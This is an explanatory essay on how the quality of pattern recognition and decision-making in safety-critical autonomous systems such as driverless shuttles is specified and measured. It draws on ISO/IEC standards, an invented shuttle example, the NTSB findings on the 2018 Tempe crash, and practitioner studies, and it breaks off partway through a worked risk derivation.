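# Quantifying the quality of pattern recognition and decision-making in safety-critical autonomous systems

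## What do these functions do, and what does quality mean for them?

A safety-critical autonomous system is a machine that works for long periods without a human operator and whose errors can injure or kill people. Examples include driverless cars and ships, drones, and robots that share factory floors with workers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), a research workshop report, describes less familiar ones: a drone that finds a fire on the wall of a building and sprays it, a wheeled robot that photographs radioactive areas of a nuclear plant, and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe by sonar. Each has to recognise what is around it and decide how to respond.

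Engineers commonly describe that work as a chain of four steps: sense, understand, decide, act. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its cameras and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, gather data. Software turns the data into a model of the surroundings, other software uses that model to plan, and the car slows down or brakes. The recognition function produces the description ("pedestrian, 20 metres ahead"), and the decision function uses it to choose an action. Both usually rely on machine learning, so their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

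An invented example shows how the chain works. A driverless shuttle carries passengers round a fixed loop at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. It approaches a pedestrian crossing twenty times an hour, and on one approach in ten somebody is on the crossing or about to step onto it. The computer and brakes need half a second to respond, and the shuttle then slows by 3 metres per second every second. It travels 2.8 metres before braking begins and another 5.1 metres while braking, so it needs about 8 metres to stop. If the recognition function first reports the pedestrian at 20 metres, the shuttle has about two seconds to spare. If it first reports the pedestrian at 6 metres, the report is correct but the shuttle cannot stop in time.

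A wrong description leads to the wrong action even if the decision function works perfectly, and the decision function can also brake too late when the description is correct. For this reason, Troubitsyna and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system and call a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component a contradiction. A component's performance can be measured, for example by the share of pedestrians it detects, but whether that performance is safe depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes, its other sensors and the street.

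### Having a function and performing it well

"The shuttle detects pedestrians" describes a function but not its quality, which includes how often detection succeeds, under which conditions, and what happens when it fails. A system can gain functions without improving in quality. LENS, an evaluation framework that Farrell and colleagues adopt, rates autonomous systems on eight capabilities, including perception. Its scale for object recognition runs from systems that can recognise a single kind of object to systems that can tell many kinds apart. The illustrative shuttle could move up that scale by learning to recognise scooters and dogs, even if it still missed one pedestrian in fifty.

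Quality depends as much on the consequences of errors as on their frequency. If the same recognition software counted passers-by for a traffic survey, missing one in fifty would hardly matter.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. In the illustration, the hazard is a shuttle that moves towards a person on the crossing and is already too close to stop. The person may still jump back, so a hazard does not always result in harm. A demand is one occasion on which a function must act correctly to prevent harm, here an approach with somebody on the crossing or about to enter it. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the shuttle, these might be the fixed loop, speeds up to 20 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and no snow or dense fog.

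A quality figure holds only for a particular operational design domain. A miss rate measured on dry summer days is poor evidence of the miss rate on a wet November evening, and two manufacturers' miss rates are hard to compare if one tested on empty suburban roads and the other outside a school. Troubitsyna and colleagues record discussions in which specialists judged the industry's operational design domains poorly specified and inconsistent, and called this a critical issue. The specialists also saw no common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a vehicle leaves its domain, as the shuttle would if fog came up halfway round the loop.

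### The four outcomes of a detection

On each approach, a person is either present or absent, and the recognition function either reports a person or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for 10,000 recorded approaches by the illustrative shuttle. All the numbers are invented.

| | Function reports a person | Function reports nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
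| Person present | 980 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Nobody present | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Three ratios summarise the table:

- Recall is the share of real persons that the function reports: 980 / (980 + 20) = 98%.
- The miss rate is one minus recall: 20 / 1,000 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of reports that are right: 980 / (980 + 90) = 91.6%.

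Accuracy, the share of all approaches on which the function is right, is 98.9%. It is a poor guide to safety, because a function that never reported anyone would miss every pedestrian and still reach 90% accuracy by being right on all 9,000 empty approaches.

Developers can usually raise recall by making a recognition function report a person on weaker evidence, but this also causes more false alarms, which tends to lower precision. If the shuttle reported a person on every approach, recall would be 100% and precision 10%, and the shuttle would brake at every crossing. False alarms can also injure people, for example when a standing passenger falls because the shuttle brakes hard unnecessarily.

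Precision also depends on how often a person is present. Suppose the same function runs on a quiet route where only one approach in a hundred has a person, and it still misses 2% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty approaches. In 10,000 approaches it produces 98 true reports and 99 false ones, so precision falls from 91.6% to just under 50%, although the software has not changed.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

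The miss rate is a failure rate per demand: the function fails on 0.02 of the occasions that matter. Operators and regulators often want to know how many failures to expect in an hour of service. If the recorded approaches resemble the real ones, the conversion is a multiplication:

failures per hour = demands per hour × failures per demand

The illustrative shuttle meets 2 demands an hour, so it fails to detect somebody 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 times an hour, or once every 25 hours of driving. On a busier street with 10 demands an hour, the same function would miss somebody once every 5 hours. The hourly figure therefore depends on both the quality of the function and how busy the street is. It suits functions that work all the time, such as steering, because they have no separate demands to count. The figure per demand suits functions that have to respond to an event, such as emergency braking.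 Safety integrity levels, the grades that functional-safety standards use to set tolerable failure rates, are defined both per hour and per demand.

Neither figure counts accidents. Between a missed pedestrian and an injury stand a second sensor, the pedestrian's own caution, and luck.

### From a vague wish to a measurable requirement

Brochures, and sometimes specifications, contain statements such as "The shuttle recognises pedestrians reliably", which nobody could show to be false. Making such a statement testable requires a scale, a way of measuring, a required level and the conditions under which these apply.

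The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a vocabulary for the first half of that job. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), the draft revision of the measurement standard ISO/IEC 25023, starts from a quantifiable property. Applying a measurement method to the property gives a basic count, which the draft calls a quality measure element. A calculation then combines two or more of these counts into a quality measure. In the illustration, the property is whether the function reports a person in time. The method is to replay recorded approaches and compare the function's reports with notes from people who have watched the recordings. The two counts are the number of approaches in which the function missed a person and the number in which a person was present. Dividing the first by the second gives the miss rate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

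Some qualities are measured on scales where division makes no sense. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a review of the standards, describes another ISO/IEC document that uses five grades for the degree to which people can take control of an AI system, from completely controllable to not controllable. These grades can be ranked, but their average has no clear meaning.

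The wish about pedestrians contains further choices that the word "recognises" conceals. Does a child on a scooter count as a pedestrian, or a person in a wheelchair? How early must the report come? With invented answers to these questions, the requirement for the shuttle might read:

*On the fixed loop, at up to 20 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting and without snow or dense fog, the recognition function reports any person on the crossing or within one metre of its edge, whether walking, riding or in a wheelchair, at least 12 metres before the shuttle reaches the crossing. It fails to do so on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches with such a person, counted on recordings that the developers did not use for training.*

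The 12 metres are the 8-metre stopping distance plus a 4-metre margin. If the invented test in the table used the same conditions, the function misses the requirement by a factor of twenty, which no one could have determined from the original sentence.

The required level of quality has to come from outside the measurement standard. ISO/IEC's draft gives no required ranges of values, on the grounds that these depend on the nature of the product, its integrity level and its users' needs. That is reasonable for a document that covers both payroll software and vehicles, but it allows a developer to follow the standard and publish a miss rate without stating what rate would be too high.

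An overall figure can also hide the cases that matter most. In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) found that many of the older measures count the functions that work. This suits conventional software, where programmers write a separate specification for each function. A trained pedestrian detector is one large function without clear boundaries, and it succeeds on some pictures and fails on others. They propose splitting the test data with the help of people who know the application, for instance by type of pedestrian and by weather, and evaluating each part separately. In the shuttle illustration, suppose that 900 of the 1,000 approaches with a person took place in daylight, with 5 misses, and 100 after dark, with 15. The overall miss rate is still 2%, but it is 0.6% by day and 15% after dark.

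Kuwajima and Ishikawa add that each measure needs a stated uncertainty, because trained components can behave erratically even within one narrow group of cases. Splitting the cases into groups makes that uncertainty harder to estimate, because each group has fewer cases.

### The standard quality models

A quality model is a checklist of the many concerns besides detecting pedestrians. The best-known family of such models is SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). Its central document, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), numbered ISO/IEC 25010:2023, divides product quality into nine characteristics. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adapts the model to AI systems. The right-hand column of the next table follows the draft of that companion's second edition, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), which the European standards body is processing in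 parallel with ISO.

| Characteristic | A question it raises for the illustrative shuttle | Added or changed for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Does it detect people at crossings as specified? | Functional adaptability; functional correctness (changed) |
| Performance efficiency | Does the report come in time on the onboard computer? | Environmental sustainability |
| Compatibility | Can it exchange data with the traffic lights? | None |
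| Interaction capability | Can passengers and operators use its controls? | User controllability; transparency |
| Reliability | Does it keep working through a day of service? | Robustness |
| Security | Can an outsider alter its data or commands? | Intervenability |
| Maintainability | Can engineers mend one fault without causing others? | None |
| Flexibility | Can the operator move it to another route? | None |
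| Safety | Does it avoid harm to people and property? | None |

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 added safety, with five parts, to the product characteristics in the previous edition, from 2011. Operational constraint means that the product keeps itself within safe limits. Risk identification means that it detects a dangerous course of events, and hazard warning means that it alerts somebody in time. A fail-safe product goes into a safe state when something breaks, and safe integration means that the product stays safe when engineers combine it with other components. The five parts mostly describe things a product can do to prevent harm. The illustrative shuttle could have all five and still hit people too often, so the list is more useful for design than for measurement. *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary by the software-architecture project arc42, comes closer to the outcome that matters because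 it describes safety as the degree to which a system avoids harm in a specified context of use.

The AI quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, has not kept up. Its first edition appeared in June 2023, and ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024) adopts it unchanged as a European standard. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* notes that it was based on the 2011 model. Its product quality model therefore has no characteristic called safety. Safety appears only in a second model, for quality in use, which covers a system's effects on the people who use it or live with it. The second edition closes this gap. Voting on the draft has ended, according to ISO's page for that edition, *Software engineering*, and arc42 lists a final draft that will replace the 2023 text. CEN's catalogue gives July 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

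Several of the AI additions to the quality model directly concern recognition and decision functions. Functional correctness, the capacity to give right results, needed a new explanation. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), a draft of the first edition, states that a certain error rate is expected from machine learning, so evaluators have to measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully. Correctness is now a matter of degree, so the quality model needs thresholds, but it does not include any.

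Robustness is the degree to which a system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances". The 2022 ISO/IEC draft mentions unfamiliar, biased, invalid and hostile inputs, outside interference and harsh environments. No test could establish robustness in this literal sense, because nobody can list every circumstance. In practice, a developer has to specify the circumstances, and the operational design domain is the natural place to start.

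Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. The illustrative shuttle has about two seconds between the first report of a pedestrian and the last moment to brake, so its intervenability would be low if a remote operator were watching several vehicles.

A separate document, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), numbered ISO/IEC TS 25058, gives guidance on evaluation. It contains no exact measurements or thresholds, again because these vary from system to system. For functional correctness, it offers a range of test methods, including scenarios that stakeholders define, simulation for systems that act physically on their environment, field trials where real conditions may differ from test conditions, and comparison with an existing system. Another method, metamorphic testing, checks a relation between inputs and outputs. For example,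 a tester might mirror a picture of the crossing and check that the reported pedestrian moves to the other side. The document also calls for training, validation and test data that differ from one another, and for tests on known groups of cases to reveal bias.

*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* finds that the standards offer too few concrete metrics and proposes its own set, which has yet to be tried in practice. For functional correctness, it adopts a simple rule from earlier research. Testers run the cases for a requirement repeatedly, and the requirement counts as fulfilled only if the share of successes exceeds a threshold that developers set beforehand, based on what stakeholders need. An ISO working group has also drafted a successor to TS 25058 that includes a set of quality measures, according to the project page *Systems and software engineering*.

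### Qualities beyond the standards

Farrell and colleagues regard the nine characteristics as too few for machines that act among people. Their report grew out of a five-day workshop in June 2024, with 30 participants from research on robotics, software agents and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property). They ask engineers to consider seven further qualities:

- privacy, including the handling of training data;
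- robustness, so that a system with a faulty part or a wrong input keeps functioning, perhaps at a lower level of service;
- trustworthiness, which they base on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability;
- sustainability, in energy use and pollution but also in benefit to all human beings;
- ethics, responsibility and accountability;
- social and cultural norms, many of which the system should abide by as humans do, above all where robots and people work closely together;
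- transparency, which includes making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system.

The seven entries overlap with one another and with the standards. Prevention of harm is close to safety, fairness could be listed under trustworthiness or ethics, and the AI model already includes robustness and transparency. Farrell and colleagues note that terms such as transparency and explainability lack universally accepted definitions. Their list describes each entry without giving a scale, so each is still as imprecise as "recognises pedestrians reliably". Social and cultural norms are the hardest to put on a scale, since a norm may differ from one town to the next and people may disagree about what it requires.

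"Social quality" is a convenient name for much of this, but it has no agreed definition. The nearest term in the standards is societal and ethical risk mitigation, which CEN's draft defines as the degree to which a system mitigates potential societal or ethical risks. A note to the definition lists fairness, privacy, accountability, labour practices and respect for the rule of law, among other things. These are too varied to measure with a single number. For recognition and decision functions, a narrower working definition is more useful: social quality is how a system's errors, risks and conduct affect different people and how well they match those people's rules and expectations.

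The shuttle illustrates both halves of the definition. One half concerns who bears the errors. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 approaches with a person involved a wheelchair user, and that 12 of the 20 misses occurred on those approaches. The miss rate is then 24% for wheelchair users and 0.8% for everybody else, although the overall rate is still 2%. For the other half, suppose that the shuttle detects everyone but rolls to within half a metre of people while they cross. Its recall is perfect and it has hit no one, yet an elderly pedestrian may stop using the crossing.

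## Why can a function work without specified or measured quality?

A developer can build the example shuttle's recognition function without deciding how many wheelchair users, or pedestrians of any kind, it may miss. Conventional safety engineering makes that decision hard to avoid. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual process. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, choose safeguards and write safety requirements, including levels of performance and reliability. Then they design and build the system and test it against those requirements.

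With machine learning, a team that has recordings, labels and a training program can produce a pedestrian detector and watch it work before anyone has set the level of quality it must reach.

### Examples take the place of a specification

In a conventional design, each component has a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that for a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples. For example, people draw a box around every pedestrian in a large collection of pictures, and training adjusts the network until its boxes resemble theirs. These examples show the right answer for the collected pictures, but they do not specify how often the function may be wrong or what it should do with a picture unlike any of them.

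Such a specification is never complete, because no team can collect every combination of camera image and lidar measurement. To fill the gaps, developers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. If the shuttle's data show adults in dry weather and in heavy rain, they probably cover adults in drizzle, but a child crouching to pick up a ball may not lie between any two examples.

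The National Academies want designers to set an accuracy target. They suggest plotting accuracy against the amount of training data, extrapolating the curve and choosing a level that balances the cost of more data, the resulting error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. This works only if somebody has established which errors the rest of the system can catch, because otherwise the target reflects only how much the team was willing to spend on data.

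### Requirements use meanings, networks use pixels

The requirement "Report any person on the crossing" refers to people and crossings, but the network receives a grid of colour values and computes with patterns in them. Troubitsyna and colleagues, reporting on a week of specialist discussions at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in April 2024, call this a "semantic gap" and regard the mapping between the two levels as an open problem. A reviewer can trace a tax rule in a payroll program to the lines of code that apply it, but nobody can point to the part of a network that applies a requirement to include people in wheelchairs.

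Because of this gap, a function can succeed for the wrong reason. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Testing it on similar pictures would not reveal the fault. The example shuttle's detector might likewise rely on the painted stripes of the crossing and miss a person who steps out three metres to one side of them.

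Mathematical proof helps only where engineers can express the property to be proved in terms of pixels. Existing methods can certify that a network's answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than a specified amount. A pedestrian who puts on a long coat changes the image by far more than that amount, though the shuttle should respond in the same way. The methods also cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

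Decision functions are easier to deal with, since they usually work with objects, positions and speeds, and the requirements are written in the same terms. The Dagstuhl specialists knew of successful experiments with formal verification of decision-making and path-planning components, but doubted that anyone could do the same for neural networks.

### Training for a good average neglects rare, dangerous cases

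Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the training set. Developers then compare versions by an average score on a test set, such as average precision, which is common for object detectors. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones.

For example, two versions of the shuttle's detector might be tested on the same 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show a person pushing a bicycle.

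| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,900 ordinary pictures | 99 | 80 |
| Errors on 100 pictures of a person pushing a bicycle | 10 | 25 |
| All errors | 109 | 105 |
| Accuracy | 98.91% | 98.95% |

A developer who chooses by accuracy alone will pick version B, even though it fails on two and a half times as many people with bicycles. The ranking also depends on the mix of pictures. If a bicycle shop opens beside the crossing and people with bicycles make up 10% of cases instead of 1%, version A's error rate rises to 1.9% and version B's to 3.2%. The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital and another hospital with very different patients then uses it.

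Developers can remedy this with cost-sensitive learning, which penalizes errors more heavily in the scenarios where they do the most harm. But someone must first list those scenarios and decide how much worse each error is, which is much of the work a team can skip by using a plain average. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The Academies call for verified levels of accuracy throughout the operational domain.

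### Nobody has a fault model for learned components

A fault model is a justified description of how something can fail. For example, a relay in a braking circuit can stick open or closed, and its contacts wear out at a rate engineers can measure. A program can contain a wrong comparison, which testers can look for by exercising both branches. Engineers use the fault model to decide what to control during development and what to test afterwards.

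Troubitsyna and colleagues report that no theory yet explains why a trained network gives right answers or when it will stop doing so, whereas physical laws allow predictions about hardware and logic allows predictions about ordinary programs. Testers therefore cannot say which tests would be sufficient. The specialists concluded that, for now, learned components belong only in functions whose failure people are prepared to accept, and that developers should use those applications to gain experience. Driverless cars on public roads already go well beyond that limit.

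Without a theory, developers depend on test results, which also rest on assumptions. For example, the National Academies recommend a novelty detector as one safeguard. It raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. Testers can measure its accuracy only on novelties they have thought of. The measured accuracy is valid if those novelties are representative of the ones the system will encounter, and nobody can check that before the system goes into service.

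### Secret data and components without a safety figure

If the training examples are the specification, a company that keeps them secret also hides its specification. The Dagstuhl participants noted that industry tends to treat training data as a competitive edge, which Troubitsyna and colleagues say makes the models harder to evaluate. An outsider who wants to know whether the shuttle's developers collected pictures of wheelchair users after dark has to rely on what the company says.

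Division of labour adds to the difficulty. Safety is a property of the whole system, so somebody has to derive the recognition function's required performance from a requirement on the vehicle. Participants in the Dagstuhl sessions on metrics called for a systematic method for doing this, and for inferring the vehicle's safety from component figures. If the illustrative shuttle's operator buys the detector from a software firm, both might leave the miss rate unspecified, because the firm can correctly say that safety depends on speed and brakes, which it does not control, and the operator can correctly say that it cannot judge a neural network.

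Car makers have two main safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. The Dagstuhl participants found that ISO 21448 is ambiguous about machine learning and gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable. They proposed attaching metrics to requirements instead of components. For the shuttle, that means setting a figure for "stops for a person on the crossing" before setting one for the detector.

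### The Tempe crash, step by step

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip.

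The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected Herzberg. The table follows the data from that moment.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
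| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

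Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. A car at 20 metres per second covers about 26 metres in that time and another 16 metres before it stops, for a total of 42 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. By this rough calculation, the system had more than three seconds after the first detection in which a correct prediction of Herzberg's path would have left room to stop.

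The NTSB described design decisions but did not draft the requirements that might have prevented them. In each case, though, the kind of requirement that was missing is fairly clear.

The system classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. A test that scores each image separately would count several errors but would not show that the classification kept changing. The missing requirement would limit how often the classification of a tracked object may change and how long the system may take to classify a person correctly.

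Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. It treated an object newly classified as "other" as stationary, and could assume that an object newly classified as a "bicycle" in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but each change removed the evidence of her movement from the prediction. A limit on the error of the predicted position, such as one metre at two seconds ahead, would have exposed the flaw if it had applied to every classification, including immediately after a change.

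Uber tested its self-driving cars in Tempe on urban and rural roads, by day and by night, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). People cross such roads between crosswalks, so the operational design domain included this case, but the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross, it had only their observed speed, and it could use that only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. There was no coverage requirement listing the road users and movements in the domain, with a required detection rate for each.

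When Uber's system recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. That concern was reasonable, but the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. A proper requirement would have specified how many needless emergency stops are tolerable over a given distance and how long the system may wait before braking. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the design did not use full braking to soften the impact, and no requirement on impact speed ruled out that design choice.

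**An unmeasured human backup.** The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time in motion looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software alone therefore doesn't explain the crash. Because Uber's design made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, her role needed a required success rate, just as a detector does.

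Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results would probably have been somewhat worse. A simple rule that a new system must perform at least as well as any safety function it replaces would have required comparing the two systems before the crash.

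Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to allow full braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's own estimate for a case it already knew about, and it gives no information about other omissions.

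### What practitioners report

Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan at the time, according to Fortune, so it may have been unusually careless. Studies of other developers find milder forms of the same difficulties. They use the term "non-functional requirement" for a requirement about how well a system does something. Troubitsyna and colleagues record that some of the Dagstuhl specialists disliked the term because it suggests that such requirements matter less than functional ones.

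Habibullah's doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), brings together several of these studies. In the first, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 10 people who build or research machine-learning systems in fields including the car industry, health care and information technology. All ten measured non-functional requirements or saw a need to. They found explainability, fairness and robustness hard to measure, and complained of missing baselines and the cost of rigorous testing.

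A survey followed between September 2021 and April 2022, with 30 usable responses. Of the 26 people who gave a view, 16 agreed that engineers' lack of awareness of these requirements is a problem, and 20 said the same of customers. When asked where such requirements should apply, 72% chose the whole system, 17% the model and only 11% the data, although the training data serve as a specification.

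A separate study of perception software for cars was based on seven group interviews with 19 people from five automotive companies. The interviewees found it hard to write complete and precise requirements at the start, and relied on operational design domains and scenarios instead. They struggled to break high-level goals down into requirements for data and its labels. Car makers and their suppliers had no shared measure of how varied a data set is. Different people labelled the same kind of object inconsistently, often without written guidelines.

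These samples are small, and Habibullah recruited the participants of the first two studies partly through personal contacts. The interviews and the survey date from 2021 and 2022, and they record opinions, not whether products with better requirements had fewer failures. They are good evidence that competent people run into these problems, but not of how common the problems are now.

Research effort is also uneven across the qualities of machine-learning systems. Habibullah and colleagues searched a large publication database for work on individual qualities and got 92,669 results for accuracy and 5,848 for safety. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that there were 21 relevant papers on traceability, the ability to follow a requirement through to the part that fulfils it, and 5 on testability. The accuracy and safety figures are unchecked search results, so the comparison is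 approximate, but the difference is too large to be explained by irrelevant results alone.

The problem is also older than today's neural networks. Many AI programs of the 1980s applied rules that people had written by hand, so learning from examples cannot be its only cause. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, reviewed the reliability measures, testing methods and formal verification available for conventional software and considered how they might apply to AI. It distinguished metrics, which are meant to measure some aspect of quality, from techniques such as systematic testing, which are meant to improve quality without necessarily quantifying the improvement. The distinction still applies. A team that adds data and drives more test kilometres can be confident that its detector is improving without knowing how good it is.

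### Is performance in operation the only measure that counts?

Some engineers would consider most of these missing requirements irrelevant. A street is an open world, where new kinds of vehicle, clothing and behaviour keep appearing. These engineers argue that no specification can list them all, so the only meaningful measure is how the system performs in use. Troubitsyna and colleagues report a moderate version of this view from the Dagstuhl discussions, in which some experts expect that, for the foreseeable future, developers will establish the integrity of learned systems by experiment rather than by a rigorous process of training and testing.

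Much of the argument is right. The National Academies agree that a system in an open world will encounter novelties even inside its operational domain, and that developers must continually detect them, collect data and retrain. Field crash rates, which now exist for driverless taxis, also reflect combinations of events that no component test covers. A miss rate measured on recordings is a prediction that only service on the road can confirm.

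Extensive operating experience can fail to reveal a gap in a function. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's test fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that between September 2016 and March 2018 Uber's cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and that in 33 of these another vehicle had run into the test car. That record looked reassuring but gave no warning about pedestrians crossing between crosswalks. A reviewer could have found this gap by checking the design against a list of road users.

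Evidence from operating experience also depends on how failure and the system are defined. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a practice they call bootstrapping, in which a company drives a certain distance with a safety driver and without a crash, takes this as evidence of safety, then drives further without the safety driver and extrapolates again. If a single crash upsets the statistics, the company may argue that it was a freak event, that somebody else caused it, or that the next software version has fixed the fault. The company can defend almost any figure unless it decided beforehand what counts as a failure and which versions count as the same system.

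A specification can be useful without being complete, though the argument also assumes otherwise. Formal methods usually model only the core functions that matter for safety. The rule "An unidentified object moving towards the vehicle's lane is an obstacle" covers a person with a bicycle, a runaway pram and things nobody has thought of. In a similar example from the National Academies, if the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle should slow down and move closer until it can. Engineers can write and test such rules without listing every object the vehicle might meet.

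Requirements and operating experience can also support each other. One proposal from the Dagstuhl sessions is to start with a strong safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use, and use its claims as an initial estimate of risk. Data from vehicles in service then raise or lower the estimate. Troubitsyna and colleagues would also count errors that hurt nobody, such as a wrong classification on an empty road, because they can reveal a weakness before it causes a crash.

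## How is a safety target turned into a required error rate?

A required error rate for a recognition function starts with a decision about how often the whole system may hurt someone. Engineers then work backwards through the events that lead to an injury and decide how many failures they can allow each component. The first decision is a value judgement, and the rest is arithmetic based on assumptions that may be wrong.

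### Four ways to set a tolerable risk

The most direct way is to state an absolute rate, as civil aviation does. There, the permitted rate of a failure falls as its effects get worse (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). A failure with minor effects, such as passenger discomfort or slightly more work for the crew, may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles also include an indicative rate.

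Whoever sets an absolute rate still has to decide which harms to count, and whether to count them per hour, per kilometre or per passenger. The size of the fleet also matters, because residents might accept a rate for one shuttle but not for a large fleet. In the shuttle illustration, suppose the operator accepts one struck pedestrian in 10 million operating hours. At that rate, a single shuttle that runs 4,000 hours a year would strike a pedestrian once every 2,500 years on average, while a fleet of 1,000 would strike one every two and a half years.

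Another principle, long familiar from French railways, is that a new system must be no worse than the one it replaces. For the shuttle, that might be a minibus with a driver. The principle gives no number until somebody measures the minibus's safety record, and one minibus on one route may not have hit anyone in twenty years. It is also unclear whether the new system must match the old one overall or in every function. Uber's test car in Tempe would probably have failed a function-by-function comparison with the standard Volvo, because Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

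The usual target for road vehicles is to be safer, on balance, than human drivers. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, give the average German driver's accident rate as about one in 100,000 hours, and expect that the real target will be to do better than good drivers. The choice of human drivers matters because the average includes drunk and exhausted ones. A target set on balance also lets gains for some people offset losses for others. Driverless vehicles would meet it if they prevented ten deaths a year among car occupants but caused four extra deaths among pedestrians.

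British safety law instead requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means a developer has to keep adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose the illustrative shuttle runs for 40,000 hours in its lifetime. At the accepted rate it would hit 0.004 pedestrians on average, and a second sensor that halved the risk would prevent 0.002 collisions. If the sensor costs €20,000, that is €10 million for each collision prevented. Whether this is grossly disproportionate depends on the value the developer puts on preventing a collision, and the answer can change when sensors get cheaper.

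These principles can be combined. For example, an absolute ceiling on risk can come with a duty to reduce the risk further where practicable. They all still require judgement. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety process in which a separate study of benefits, harms, human autonomy and fairness influences what developers treat as acceptably safe.

### From one collision in 10 million hours to one miss in 10,000

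With the operator's target of one struck pedestrian in 10 million hours, the illustrative derivation takes three steps:

1. Somebody steps out in front of the shuttle once per 100 hours. In 10 million hours this happens 100,000 times.
2. When the recognition function misses the person, other protections avert nine collisions in ten. They include an independent distance sensor that can apply the brakes, and the person's own jump backwards. Ten misses therefore lead to one collision.
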